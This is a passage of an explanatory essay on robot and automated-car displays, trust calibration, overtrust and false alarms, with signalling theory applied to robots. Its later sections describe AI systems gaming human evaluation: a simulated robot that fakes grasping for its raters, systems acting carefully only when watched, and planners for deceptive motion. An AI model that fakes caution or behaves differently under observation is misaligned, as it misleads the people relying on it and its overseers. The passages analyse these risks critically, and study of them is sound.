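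The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Only four or five of Holländer and colleagues' participants saw a green figure on a car that didn't stop. If each had a 35 percent chance of stepping out, there would be a 12 to 18 percent chance that none of them did. Their participants had also seen only eight correct runs before the error, so they had less reason to depend on the display.

The people who stepped out had reason to trust the light, because the researchers had told them what it meant and it had always been right. Kaleefathullah and colleagues also varied the timing, so that the light came on a second before the car began to brake for some participants and a second after for others. The early light made people cross sooner, but both groups were about equally likely to step out at the first failure. When the display failed again after 12 more normal crossings, nobody in the early-light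 group stepped out, but some people in the late-light group did. The researchers suggest that people who saw the light early had time to learn to wait and check that the car was slowing down.

In all five countries, Oehl and colleagues also saw people rely too much on the light when it contradicted the car's motion. Distrust causes problems too. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), drivers in a simulator turned left in front of an automated car with a display, and the researchers warned some of them that the display might be false. The 2026 version of the study reports that when people had little trust in the display, using it made the encounter less efficient.

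### Whom the display is for

A car's display can mislead someone even when it is accurate. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might light up because it is stopping for another pedestrian further down the road. Someone standing closer to the car might see the same light and step out while the car is still moving. They recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may not be meant for them.

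"I see you" and "I am yielding to you" are therefore different messages. A car may detect a pedestrian and still not stop, because it has the right of way or is too close to brake. A light that shows only detection would be accurate in either case, but a pedestrian who took it as an invitation to cross would be in danger. Most of the displays in these experiments signalled yielding, so the results are weaker evidence about what people would do if a car signalled only that it had seen them.

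The problem grows with the number of cars. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street with automated cars in two lanes. A car that yielded displayed either "Walk" or "Braking", but the car in the other lane might not yield. People took 13.4 to 15.0 seconds on average to start crossing when the cars in both lanes had displays, compared with 11.7 seconds when neither did. A display in the far lane also drew attention away from the near lane, where the first danger was. When the near cars had no display, the far cars received 17 percent of people's looks at cars if they also had no display, 27 percent if they displayed "Walk" or "Stop", and 34 percent if they displayed "Braking" or "Driving".

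Some people then spent unusually little time looking at the car that wasn't yielding and waiting for it. Ye and colleagues counted these people as misled, although a car would not necessarily have hit them. This happened mainly when a car in the far lane yielded and one in the near lane did not. In those cases, "Walk" misled people more often than "Braking". That makes sense, because "Walk" is advice about the whole street, while "Braking" describes only one car. A machine that has detected a hazard should probably display what it has detected or what it is doing, and leave people to decide whether it is safe to move.

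People may also draw conclusions from a display that stays dark. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that a light that encourages crossing when it is on may discourage crossing when it is off, and that researchers have paid little attention to this. A dark display might mean that the car isn't yielding, hasn't detected anyone, or has a broken display.

Automated cars on real roads have used simpler signals than many in simulators. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz got permission in California and Nevada to use turquoise exterior lights that show when its automated driving system is on. The lights don't show whether the system has noticed a pedestrian. Waymo has used the display on the roof of its robotaxis to show that a car is letting somebody cross.

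### Three meanings of an amber light

Suppose a robot cart delivering hospital supplies comes down a corridor with an amber light flashing. The light could mean any of three things, and a nurse who sees it should respond differently to each.

| Message | Why the light is on | What the nurse should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I am dangerous" | The cart is heavy, and its light flashes whenever it moves. | Keep out of its way. |
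| "I have seen danger" | The cart has detected spilled liquid on the floor ahead. | Look for the spill and keep people off it. |
| "I am unsure" | The cart can't tell whether a dark patch on the floor is liquid or a shadow. | Check the patch, and don't rely on the cart's judgment. |

The riskiest mistake is to read "I am dangerous" as "I have seen danger". The nurse may conclude that the cart has detected her and will stop, but its light would flash even in an empty corridor. The light is a valid warning about the cart, not evidence that the cart has recognized a hazard. Confusing "I am unsure" with "I have seen danger" may lead her to waste time looking for a hazard that doesn't exist, or to dismiss a real spill as the cart's uncertainty.

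Some displays on cars also warn of the danger the car itself poses. In *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons*, Yang, Sun and colleagues studied displays that show how risky it currently is to cross in front of a car. A car could estimate this risk from its speed and its distance to a crossing, even if its sensors had missed the person waiting there.

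Colour alone doesn't settle the meaning, because designers use the same colours in incompatible ways.

| System | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed light for a meat-cutting robot | Normal operation | Somebody is approaching | Somebody is in the workspace |
| Robot arm in the block-assembly study | The arm will stop for a hand | Not used | The arm will not stop for a hand |
| Virtual car with a walking figure or a hand | The car will stop | The car will not stop | Not used |

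A worker who learned from the block-assembly robot that a green light means the robot will stop for her could be badly hurt by the meat-cutting robot, whose green light may only mean that its camera hasn't detected her.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, reserves green indicator lights for normal conditions, yellow for abnormal ones and red for hazardous ones. These colors tell a trained operator roughly how urgent a problem is, but not what it is. Yellow could indicate a spill on the floor or an object that a cart can't identify. On the road, amber is already used for turn signals, hazard lights and the traffic light that comes before red, which is one reason designers chose turquoise for automated driving. *Pedestrians' interaction with eHMI-equipped autonomous vehicles* (2025), a review, calls for standard designs, as do Oehl and colleagues.

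A standard helps only people who have learned it. In most of these experiments, researchers explained the signals to participants beforehand, and *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that people understood a car's display more easily after instruction. A hospital can train its nurses, but a visitor may see the cart only once and may not notice the signal. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had to make their light band brighter because people in early tests sometimes missed it.

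Words can let people tell the three messages apart without training. "Heavy cart", "Wet floor ahead" and "Checking the floor" are hard to confuse for someone who can hear or read them in time. Designers can write such phrases in advance, or a language model can generate them on the spot, though generated phrases may not match what the system has detected.

The cart could also mark the hazard itself. Pascher and colleagues distinguish signals that appear at the relevant place in the room from signals such as a flashing light, which people have to connect to that place themselves. If the cart projected a bright outline around the spill, anyone in the corridor could see which hazard it had detected. An outline around a harmless shadow would reveal a false alarm, and an outline around only half of a puddle would show the nurse which half the cart had missed.

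## Trust that matches what the robot can do

Suppose a driverless forklift flashes a light when it judges that passing a worker would be dangerous, for example because its load has come loose. A worker who knows what the light means still has to decide how much to rely on it. If she relies on it too little, she wastes time checking for dangers the forklift has already ruled out, but if she relies on it too much, she may walk in front of the forklift when its camera has failed.

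*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as walking past a forklift without looking up. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A worker in a hurry may walk past a forklift she distrusts, and an operator who trusts an automatic system may not have time to switch it on.

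Lee and See use four terms for how well trust fits a machine:

- *Calibration* is how closely trust corresponds to what the machine can do.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.
- *Functional specificity* is how far trust applies to particular functions and not to the machine as a whole.
- *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next.

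Suppose the forklift detects 99 percent of workers in good light and 80 percent in the dark. If four out of five workers pass it in good light, it detects about 95 percent overall. A worker who always expects 95 percent is right about the average, but her trust lacks temporal specificity, so she trusts the forklift too much in the dark. A worker who expects 96 percent in good light and 94 percent in the dark knows that it does worse in the dark, but his trust has poor resolution because it changes much less than the detection rate. A worker whose trust lacks functional specificity might assume that the forklift is good at detecting people because it stacks pallets neatly.

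Injuries depend on what people do, so for safety, *trust calibration* is best measured by how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability in that situation. *Overtrust* is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours because the crew didn't intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. People can also rely on a system too little. Some paper mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

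### When higher trust is a bad result

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a robot and treat a higher rating as an improvement. Che and colleagues, for instance, list increased trust among the benefits of their robot's vibrating signals. That was reasonable in their experiment, because the signals also helped people decide correctly when to walk in front of the robot. But a pleasant voice might raise trust ratings without making a robot better at noticing people, and anyone who became less careful as a result would be in more danger.

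*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment with construction-style tasks in which people's trust fell sharply when the robot made a mistake. The robot's expressions then restored some of that trust, mostly in a delivery task. An expression doesn't make the next delivery more reliable, so if the fall in trust was justified, restoring it may have produced overtrust. For tasks in which the robot gathers information, the paper recommends showing people evidence, such as a photo of the workspace. This seems safer because people can check the photo.

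People may trust a robot more when it shows them less. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Massachusetts Lowell found that operators trusted a robot more when they were less aware of its situation, according to a project report on the grants website Grantome. Feedback about the robot's status could also raise trust, but it gave operators more work. It is therefore impossible to tell from a trust rating alone whether an operator has learned more or noticed less.

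A questionnaire at the end of a run also misses changes in trust along the way, and the first and last events can distort the answers, as Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*. In the team's earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), people's trust depended more on their own actions than on how well the robot performed.

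Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, distinguish a person's trust from a robot's *trustworthiness*, which they define as how far the robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance. They want designers to maximize trustworthiness rather than trust. By this standard, a display that makes someone rely less on a robot with a dirty camera is a success.

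### The emergency guide robot

In the best-known demonstration of overtrust in robots, Robinette and colleagues simulated a fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Each participant first interacted with a robot in an ordinary guidance task, and for half of them the robot performed badly. Minutes later, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot led people away from clearly marked emergency exits, and all 26 participants followed it.

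All 26 participants followed the robot. The sample is small, but if fewer than about 87 percent of similar people would follow the robot in the same set-up, the chance of this result would be less than 2.5 percent. For the 13 who had seen it perform badly, the corresponding threshold is about 75 percent.

The researchers then tested what would make people stop following the robot. Five people who had seen it break down still trusted it, Computerworld reported. In another test, the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture piled up inside. Two went where it pointed, and two stayed beside it instead of leaving through a fire exit. Only errors the robot made during the emergency itself convinced people not to follow it, and even those didn't convince everyone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The groups were tiny, but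 the results suggest that a sign of trouble at the moment of decision affects people more than the memory of an earlier failure. That is a point in favour of displays that show a robot's current limits.

It is less clear that the participants followed because they trusted the robot. CBS News reported that the researchers thought people saw it as an authority figure. But the researchers also considered that participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or assumed they had to follow to complete the experiment. Any of these would lead people to follow the robot even if they didn't trust it much.

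Later work supports parts of the result and limits others. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier real-world evacuation study in virtual reality, following a preregistered plan. The robot again tried to lead people to a distant, unfamiliar exit when nearer ones were available. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust closely matched those in the physical building. So the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on one particular corridor, though people in virtual reality have even more reason to know the fire isn't real.

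Participants in the original experiment had no crowd to follow. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) found that most people follow a simulated crowd when it runs towards a different exit from the one the robot indicates. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained its directions. Explanations can therefore save lives, but they also make a robot's wrong directions more dangerous.

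In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner describes another team's evacuation test in which only about 12 percent of people followed the robot. Wagner, who worked on the original experiment, also warns researchers not to assume that laboratory results apply to real emergencies, when people are tense, confused and inattentive. The staged fire therefore shows that people can follow a robot they have just seen fail, but how often they would do so in a real fire is uncertain.

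### Systems that show when they may be wrong

People can't judge from a machine's overall success rate whether to rely on it at a given moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a decision aid that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw continual updates on the aid's confidence. A slide deck from NDIA, an American defence industry association, describes the display as showing the current confidence level and its trend over time.

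Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence for showing uncertainty, because the display changed what pilots did and not just how they felt. But these were instructor pilots who were watching their instruments and had 28 attempts to learn what the display meant. The result may not apply to a warehouse visitor who glances at a forklift without that training or practice.

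A robot can also warn people with its body. *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, by van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, describes two experiments in which some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, while for others the gestures predicted nothing. The paper concludes that the warnings improved the interaction. The idea is that people who know a mistake is likely can take preventive action, so the gesture is useful only if it comes before the mistake and appears more often before mistakes than before successes.

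Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how much this matters. In their task, a person describes puzzle pieces to an AI model, which picks each piece from a set of 24 and places it. The person can't see the board, and the model can't see the target pattern. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked them how confident the model sounded and whether they would accept each placement or intervene.

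Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the model's original messages. The second added a precise description of the piece the model had placed. The third and fourth added both that description and an expression of uncertainty, or *hedge*. In the third, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add a hedge to roughly half of the wrong placements. In the fourth, a hedge appeared whenever the model's estimate of its uncertainty was high. The fifth used the original messages but let people see the board.

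| What participants saw | How confident the model sounded (0 to 100) | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | Right decisions per 100 placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Precise description | 85.7 | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong placements | 58.5 | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 56.6 | 60% | 50% | 54 |
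| Original message and visible board | 83.3 | 65% | 30% | 68 |

The last column combines the two acceptance rates, given that only about 36 percent of the recorded placements were correct. A right decision means accepting a correct placement or intervening after a wrong one.

The two hedging versions sounded almost equally unsure, but well-placed hedges led to 67 right decisions per 100, while the model's own hedges led to only 54, slightly fewer than the same descriptions without hedges. Confidence ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. The precise description gave people something to compare with their instructions, so they accepted fewer wrong placements even though the model sounded no less confident.

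No working system could place hedges as well as the researchers did, because they knew which placements were wrong. The recorded model was GPT-4.1, from 2025, but the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also had trouble identifying their own mistakes in this task. If each model had hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median, it would have flagged 57 to 68 percent of its wrong placements, but also 41 to 48 percent of its correct ones. The participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences.

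Warnings about a robot's physical limits may be easier to target. In Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026), researchers from the university and Siemens describe a monitor that alerts an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely, for example because it is on a slippery floor, holding an object or surrounded by people. The operator can then move the humanoid somewhere less risky before anyone needs to stop it. The researchers used simulations to find such situations, including rare ones that would be dangerous to test on a real robot.

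### Most warnings can be false alarms

Even an accurate display can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 of the forklift's passages is dangerous, and its light flashes during 95 percent of dangerous passages and 5 percent of safe ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 passages.

| | Light flashes | Light stays off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous passages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe passages | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
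| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flashes, or about 16 percent, mark real danger. Safe passages are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of the flashes to be right, the light would have to come on in fewer than 1 percent of safe passages. In a loading bay where one passage in ten is dangerous, about 68 percent of the same light's flashes would be right, so workers who move between the two areas should interpret a flash differently in each.

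It is still worth stepping back when the light flashes, because a flash raises the probability of danger from 1 percent to 16 percent. If stepping back takes three seconds, responding to every flash takes about half an hour in total over 10,000 passages and could prevent up to 95 dangerous encounters. But a worker on the warehouse floor sees only that about five flashes in six come to nothing, and she may stop looking up when the light flashes.

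The best evidence on this from robots comes from *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, in which Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed a 2012 experiment by Desai's team. Participants guided a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. They could let the robot drive itself or share control with it, and the researchers made it less reliable on some stretches. After every navigation error, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty.

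Among participants who changed the robot's mode after a warning, those who had left more warnings unanswered took longer to respond to the latest one (a correlation of 0.475). They reported less trust in the robot (−0.40) but relied on it more, leaving it in full autonomy for more of the run (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way of controlling it.

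The correlations fit the idea that people tune out frequent warnings, but they don't prove it. Someone who leaves a failing robot in charge will probably hear more warnings for that reason alone. The messages also reported real errors, so the experiment can't show how people respond to false alarms.

People may also overreact to poor warnings. In the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the model's own hedges appeared on about half the placements and were poorly matched to its errors. The hedges made participants more suspicious of all the placements, and they accepted only 60 percent of the correct ones, compared with 79 percent when they saw the descriptions without hedges. Perhaps they would have learned to ignore the hedges after weeks of seeing how often the model was right. Similarly, a new employee might jump back at every flash of the forklift's light, while an experienced colleague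 barely notices it.

### When no warning looks like an all-clear

Workers can also learn to rely on the light staying off. In the example, only 5 of the 9,410 passages without a flash are dangerous, or about one in 1,900. Workers can reasonably relax when the light is off, as long as the forklift keeps detecting 95 percent of dangers.

Suppose that, before the warehouse installed the light, workers noticed 90 percent of dangers and missed 10 dangers in every 10,000 passages. If they stop looking and depend on the light, they miss 5. But if dust on the camera lowers its detection rate to 80 percent, they miss 20, twice as many as with no light. The light flashes a little less often, which may make the warehouse seem safer.

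Research on partly automated cars shows that people cope badly when the automation fails without a warning. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a study in which 75 percent of participants couldn't keep the car in its lane after the automation silently switched off. In another study, even drivers who were watching the road drifted out of their lane. The drivers may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that they were safe, or they may just have needed time to work out what to do. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group many correct warnings and another group none, then compare how quickly each responds to a failure without a warning.

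The slalom experiment is somewhat reassuring because people usually didn't wait for a warning before taking or giving back control. Only 39 of the 400 mode changes in the conditions that Kaniarasu and colleagues analysed followed one. But these people knew the robot they were steering was unreliable, whereas the warehouse workers have seen thousands of passages without a warning end safely.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts the same problem in medicine. If a generally accurate AI model leaves a finding out of its report, a clinician who relies on it probably won't look for the finding independently, because an omission gives them nothing to question, as a wrong statement would. This prediction is based on earlier research on automation, not on an experiment.

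A display can make a missed hazard easier to spot by showing everything the system has detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver encountered six hazards that the automated car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and no alarm sounded. Some drivers saw a coloured box around every object the car had detected, some saw a line showing the car's planned path, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Drivers with the boxes could notice that a pedestrian didn't have one, and drivers with the path could see that it ran through the hazard.

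The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most. Awareness seems to have been what helped drivers take over better, so a manufacturer that chose its display by trust ratings could pick the less useful one.

The forklift could project an outline around each worker it detects, as the hospital cart could around a spill. A worker who saw no outline around herself would know that the forklift hadn't detected her or that the projector was broken, and would keep clear either way. But she would have to remember to look for the outline.

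### Estimating trust from behaviour

If a robot could tell that someone was relying on it too much, it could save its warnings for that person. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose detecting poorly calibrated trust from people's behaviour. In a related experiment summarized in the NDIA slides, each of several kinds of cue improved trust calibration compared with no cue. The slides recommend showing such cues only when someone's trust clearly needs correcting, which would also mean fewer warnings for people to tune out.

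For example, the forklift detects only 80 percent of workers in the dark, so a worker who keeps stepping into a dark aisle without looking is relying on it too much, regardless of how much trust she would report on a questionnaire. The forklift could sound a chime for her and stay quiet for a colleague who always checks. But this method can't protect workers the forklift fails to detect.

Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, tried to estimate trust while people mixed chemicals with the help of a robot arm. Their software tracked where people directed their attention, how far they moved from their starting position, how well their hand speed matched the robot's, and how soon they responded to its movements. It also used features of the robot's own motion, such as smoothness. The delay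 in responding, for example, is:

delay = |t_H − t_R| / τ

Here t_R is when the robot starts to move, t_H is when the person does, and τ is how long the robot's movement lasts. If the movement lasts four seconds and the person starts one second after the robot, the delay is 0.25.

The best model classified trust correctly about 84 percent of the time, but it learned to predict which of two robot movements a person preferred as the more trustworthy. The movements differed in duration, distance from the body and how high the robot's hand rose near the person's head. Someone can prefer a slower, more distant movement without being more willing to rely on the robot, so this result doesn't show that the software can detect overtrust.

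The individual signs are also ambiguous. People tend to look at a robot for less time as they become more confident in it, but a worker who never looks at the forklift may not know it is there. Some earlier studies found that uneasy people move around more, while others found that they freeze until the robot has finished. To detect overtrust, researchers would need to record when people rely on a robot in situations where it is likely to fail, and train the software on those decisions instead of on preferences.

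## When a display of caution stops showing recognition

Suppose a supermarket robot pushes a trolley of glass bottles. When it detects a child nearby, it slows down and hunches over the trolley, and parents learn that the hunch means it has detected their child. Customers like the gesture, so the store manager asks the maker to have the robot hunch whenever it is in the toy aisle. Parents there see the same posture but can no longer tell from it whether the robot has detected anyone.

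Biologists and economists have long studied this kind of problem, because animals and people can also gain by appearing stronger, safer or more trustworthy than they are.

### Which displays are hard to fake

*Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) gives the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition of a *signal* as an act or physical feature that changes how other animals behave, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the animals responding to it evolved to do so. A *cue* also provides information, but that isn't its purpose. For example, a wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy to catch, which doesn't help the deer. When these definitions are applied to robots, design takes the place of evolution.

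| Term | Meaning | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | An informative feature that nobody designed to inform | The trolley rattles more when it is full, so shoppers can hear that it is heavy. |
| Signal | A feature that designers add or keep because of how people respond to it | The robot chimes before it reverses. |
| Index | A display that is hard to fake because the state it indicates produces it | The robot projects an outline around a child, using the position its detector has just calculated. |
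| Cheap talk | A message that costs nothing to send and commits the sender to nothing | The robot plays the phrase "I'm being careful". |
| Costly signal | A signal that stays honest because faking it would cost more than it gains | The maker promises a large payment to anyone the robot hits, which would ruin the maker of a careless robot. |

A movement can start as a cue and become a signal. If a robot brakes only to avoid a collision, its braking is a cue. The braking becomes a signal once a designer makes it more pronounced so that people notice it, and somebody then has a reason to make the robot brake even when there is nothing to brake for.

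An index is less reliable in a robot than in an animal. Smaldino's example of an index is a nightclub bouncer flexing his biceps at an unruly customer. The bouncer can't quickly fake his muscles, but a programmer can quickly disconnect the supermarket robot's projector from its detector and have it draw outlines wherever the maker likes. Even a genuine outline shows only that the robot detected the broken glass, not that it judged the glass dangerous.

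Cheap talk can still be honest. Smaldino notes that honest signals are expected when both sides want the same thing, or when they are likely to meet repeatedly. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed what happens when the two sides' interests differ somewhat. Suppose the danger from the trolley ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and parents want their reaction to match it exactly. The maker wants their reaction to be 0.1 lower, so that they keep shopping. Parents know this, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual reaction and the one it wants.

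In that case, free messages can distinguish at most two levels of danger, with the boundary at 0.7. Parents who hear "low danger" react at 0.35, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high danger" react at 0.85. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the maker wants a reaction of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. With a finer scale, the maker would gain by understating the danger, and parents would stop believing its messages. If the maker wanted reactions to be 0.25 or more below the true danger, parents would learn nothing from free messages. So a robot's phrases may describe the worst dangers accurately and still be too reassuring about moderate ones.

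### Why slowing down can be faked

Slowing down takes time, so it seems more trustworthy than a recorded phrase. The biologist Amotz Zahavi made the general argument in the mid-1970s. Hurd explains in *Honest Signaling* that, in this theory, a signal is reliable because it is wasteful and only the most able animals can bear the waste. Maynard Smith and other theorists were sceptical. In Fraser's account of costly signalling, signals between parties with conflicting interests can be reliable if deception is possible but unprofitable.

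The supermarket robot's maker might well save money by having it fake recognition of children. Suppose the robot passes shoppers 200 times a day, a child is dangerously close on 10 of those passes, and each slowdown adds four seconds. A robot that recognizes children and slows down only for them loses 40 seconds a day. A robot that can't recognize children and slows down for everyone loses 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, but losing that time is probably much cheaper than developing a reliable child detector.

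A robot that fakes caution can also save time by slowing down only in the toy aisle, or only when an adult is looking. The whole pattern of slowing down near children and moving at normal speed elsewhere is hard to fake, but a parent can't see it by watching the robot pass once.

Fake displays can last a long time if genuine ones are common. Smaldino describes the harmless scarlet kingsnake, whose stripes resemble those of the venomous coral snake. Predators avoid both as long as there are enough coral snakes to make avoiding the harmless ones worthwhile. Similarly, if most robots that hunch have noticed a child, parents have good reason to believe that the next one has too, even if it hunches on a timer.

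### What a display is worth as evidence

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the robot has recognized the danger to her child. How much a hunch should change her mind depends on how often the robot hunches when it has recognized danger and how often it does so when it hasn't. If it hunches in 90 percent of recognized cases and 5 percent of unrecognized ones, the new probability is:

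P(recognized | hunch) = (0.7 × 0.90) / (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.63 / 0.645, or about 0.98

The table compares this robot with two that hunch more freely.

| Hunches when it has recognized danger | Hunches when it hasn't | Probability of recognition after a hunch | Probability of recognition after no hunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

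The robot in the middle row would score best on a test that only checked whether it hunches when it recognizes a danger. But its hunch is much weaker evidence, because the robot also hunches in most cases where it has recognized nothing. A parent who mistakes this robot for the one in the top row will think her chance of being wrong is 2 percent when it is actually 21 percent.

The middle robot's failure to hunch should still lower her confidence to 0.23. She learns nothing from whether the robot in the bottom row hunches.

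An observer would learn more from repeated hunches by the middle robot only if its false hunches were independent of each other. Six or seven hunches would then give about as much evidence as one from the top robot. But if the robot hunches because it is in the toy aisle, a tenth hunch there adds nothing to the first.

### How caution becomes performative

The toy aisle is an example of a script tied to a place. Somebody marks an area on the robot's map, and the robot slows down or changes posture whenever it enters. This practice is well documented in warehouse and hospital robots, whose operators routinely draw slow zones, often for good reasons such as a blind corner. A robot in such a zone, like the kitchen robot that slows down for every pan, misleads only people who think it has noticed something itself. The yielding cars in Schmidt and colleagues' virtual street misled some pedestrians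 in the same way.

A robot might also learn to look careful through training. Developers sometimes train robots by showing people video clips and rewarding the behaviour those viewers prefer. Suppose raters watch 100 clips, five of which show a child dangerously close to the robot. A robot that recognizes children slows down in those five and looks brisk in the other 95, while one that slows down for everybody looks careful in all 100. If raters reward a careful appearance, training will favour the second robot, even if it can't recognize a child.

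In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. It is conjecture that a physical robot would learn to fake caution in this way, but the mechanism is the same, since training would reward what looks right to people. Campagna and colleagues trained software to predict which movements people find trustworthy, and it would create this risk if developers used it as a reward.

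A maker's interests can also make a display of caution unreliable as a sign of recognition, even without any training. Customers can see a robot's posture in a sales video but not whether it recognizes hazards, so the maker may gain more from improving the posture. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. The question is named after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters for a handsomer man to send, and the woman who receives them falls in love without knowing who wrote them.

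Sellers of any safety product have this incentive, but the idea that a robot maker has added a false display of caution because of it is conjecture. Makers also have a reason to want recognition that works, since injuries lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Digit 5's squat attracted a lot of publicity, but a posture that helps sales can still be a response to detecting a person.

Finally, a system may act carefully only when somebody is watching. To do this, it needs some information about whether it is being observed, and its programming or training has to favor caution more when it is. Volkswagen built such a system into its diesel cars. The software used data such as the car's speed and steering wheel position to detect an emissions test, and it ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. American regulators announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the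 legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

In robots, this route to performative caution is still conjecture, and most of the relevant evidence comes from language models. But robots can already adjust their displays to an observer. Nikolaidis and colleagues built a planner that exaggerates a robot's motion where a particular person can see it, to make the robot's goal clearer. A designer could use the same calculation to make a robot behave most carefully where people are looking.

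A robot that slows down only when people are around isn't necessarily doing it for show, since they are also the people it could hurt.

### Motion designed to mislead

Dragan showed that the mathematics of legible motion can also produce deceptive motion. A legible path makes the robot's real goal seem likely as early as possible. A deceptive path does this for a decoy:

deceptive path = the path that maximizes ∫ P(G_decoy | path up to time t) dt

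The path still has to end at the real goal. In the two-bottle example, an arm that swung out to the right led an observer to assign a probability of 0.94 to the right-hand bottle being its target. An arm reaching for the left-hand bottle can make the same swing and turn at the last moment.

Dragan compared this strategy, called *exaggerating*, with two others. A *switching* path points towards each goal in turn, and an *ambiguous* path keeps both equally likely for as long as possible. In an online study with 313 usable participants, people watched part of a dot's path, guessed its goal and rated their confidence. The exaggerating path deceived them most, followed by the ambiguous one. This fits the theory, because an exaggerating path makes people confident in the wrong goal, while an ambiguous path only leaves them unsure.

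In a study with 120 participants, a deceptive reach by a real robot arm also misled people much more than a direct reach did. Some people kept their first guess even after the arm had started moving towards the other bottle. One suggested that the arm was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening".

In a third study, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot tricked them. Seven thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, three blamed the way the arm was built, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. On average, people trusted the robot less afterwards and rated it a better opponent. The fall in trust seemed larger among those who thought the trick was deliberate, though the groups were too small to be sure.

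To fake caution, a designer could replace the decoy goal with R, the explanation that the robot has recognized the hazard:

path that looks careful = the path that maximizes ∫ P(R | path up to time t) dt

A planner can solve this whether or not R is true. It needs a model of what parents expect a careful robot to do, but it doesn't need to represent glass as dangerous. Some displays are still easier to fake than others. A robot can slow down or hunch without any information about a child, but unless it has detected where she is, it can curve around her only by luck.

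Dragan's experiments were about goals, so they don't show how many people would believe faked caution. But they suggest that people would be slow to suspect it, since participants readily found innocent explanations for odd movements. Faked caution would also be harder to expose than the deception in the game, where everyone learned the truth within seconds, when the robot took the other bottle. A supermarket robot that hasn't noticed a child usually passes her without touching her, so her parents still think it was careful.

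### Is it wrong for a robot to look afraid?

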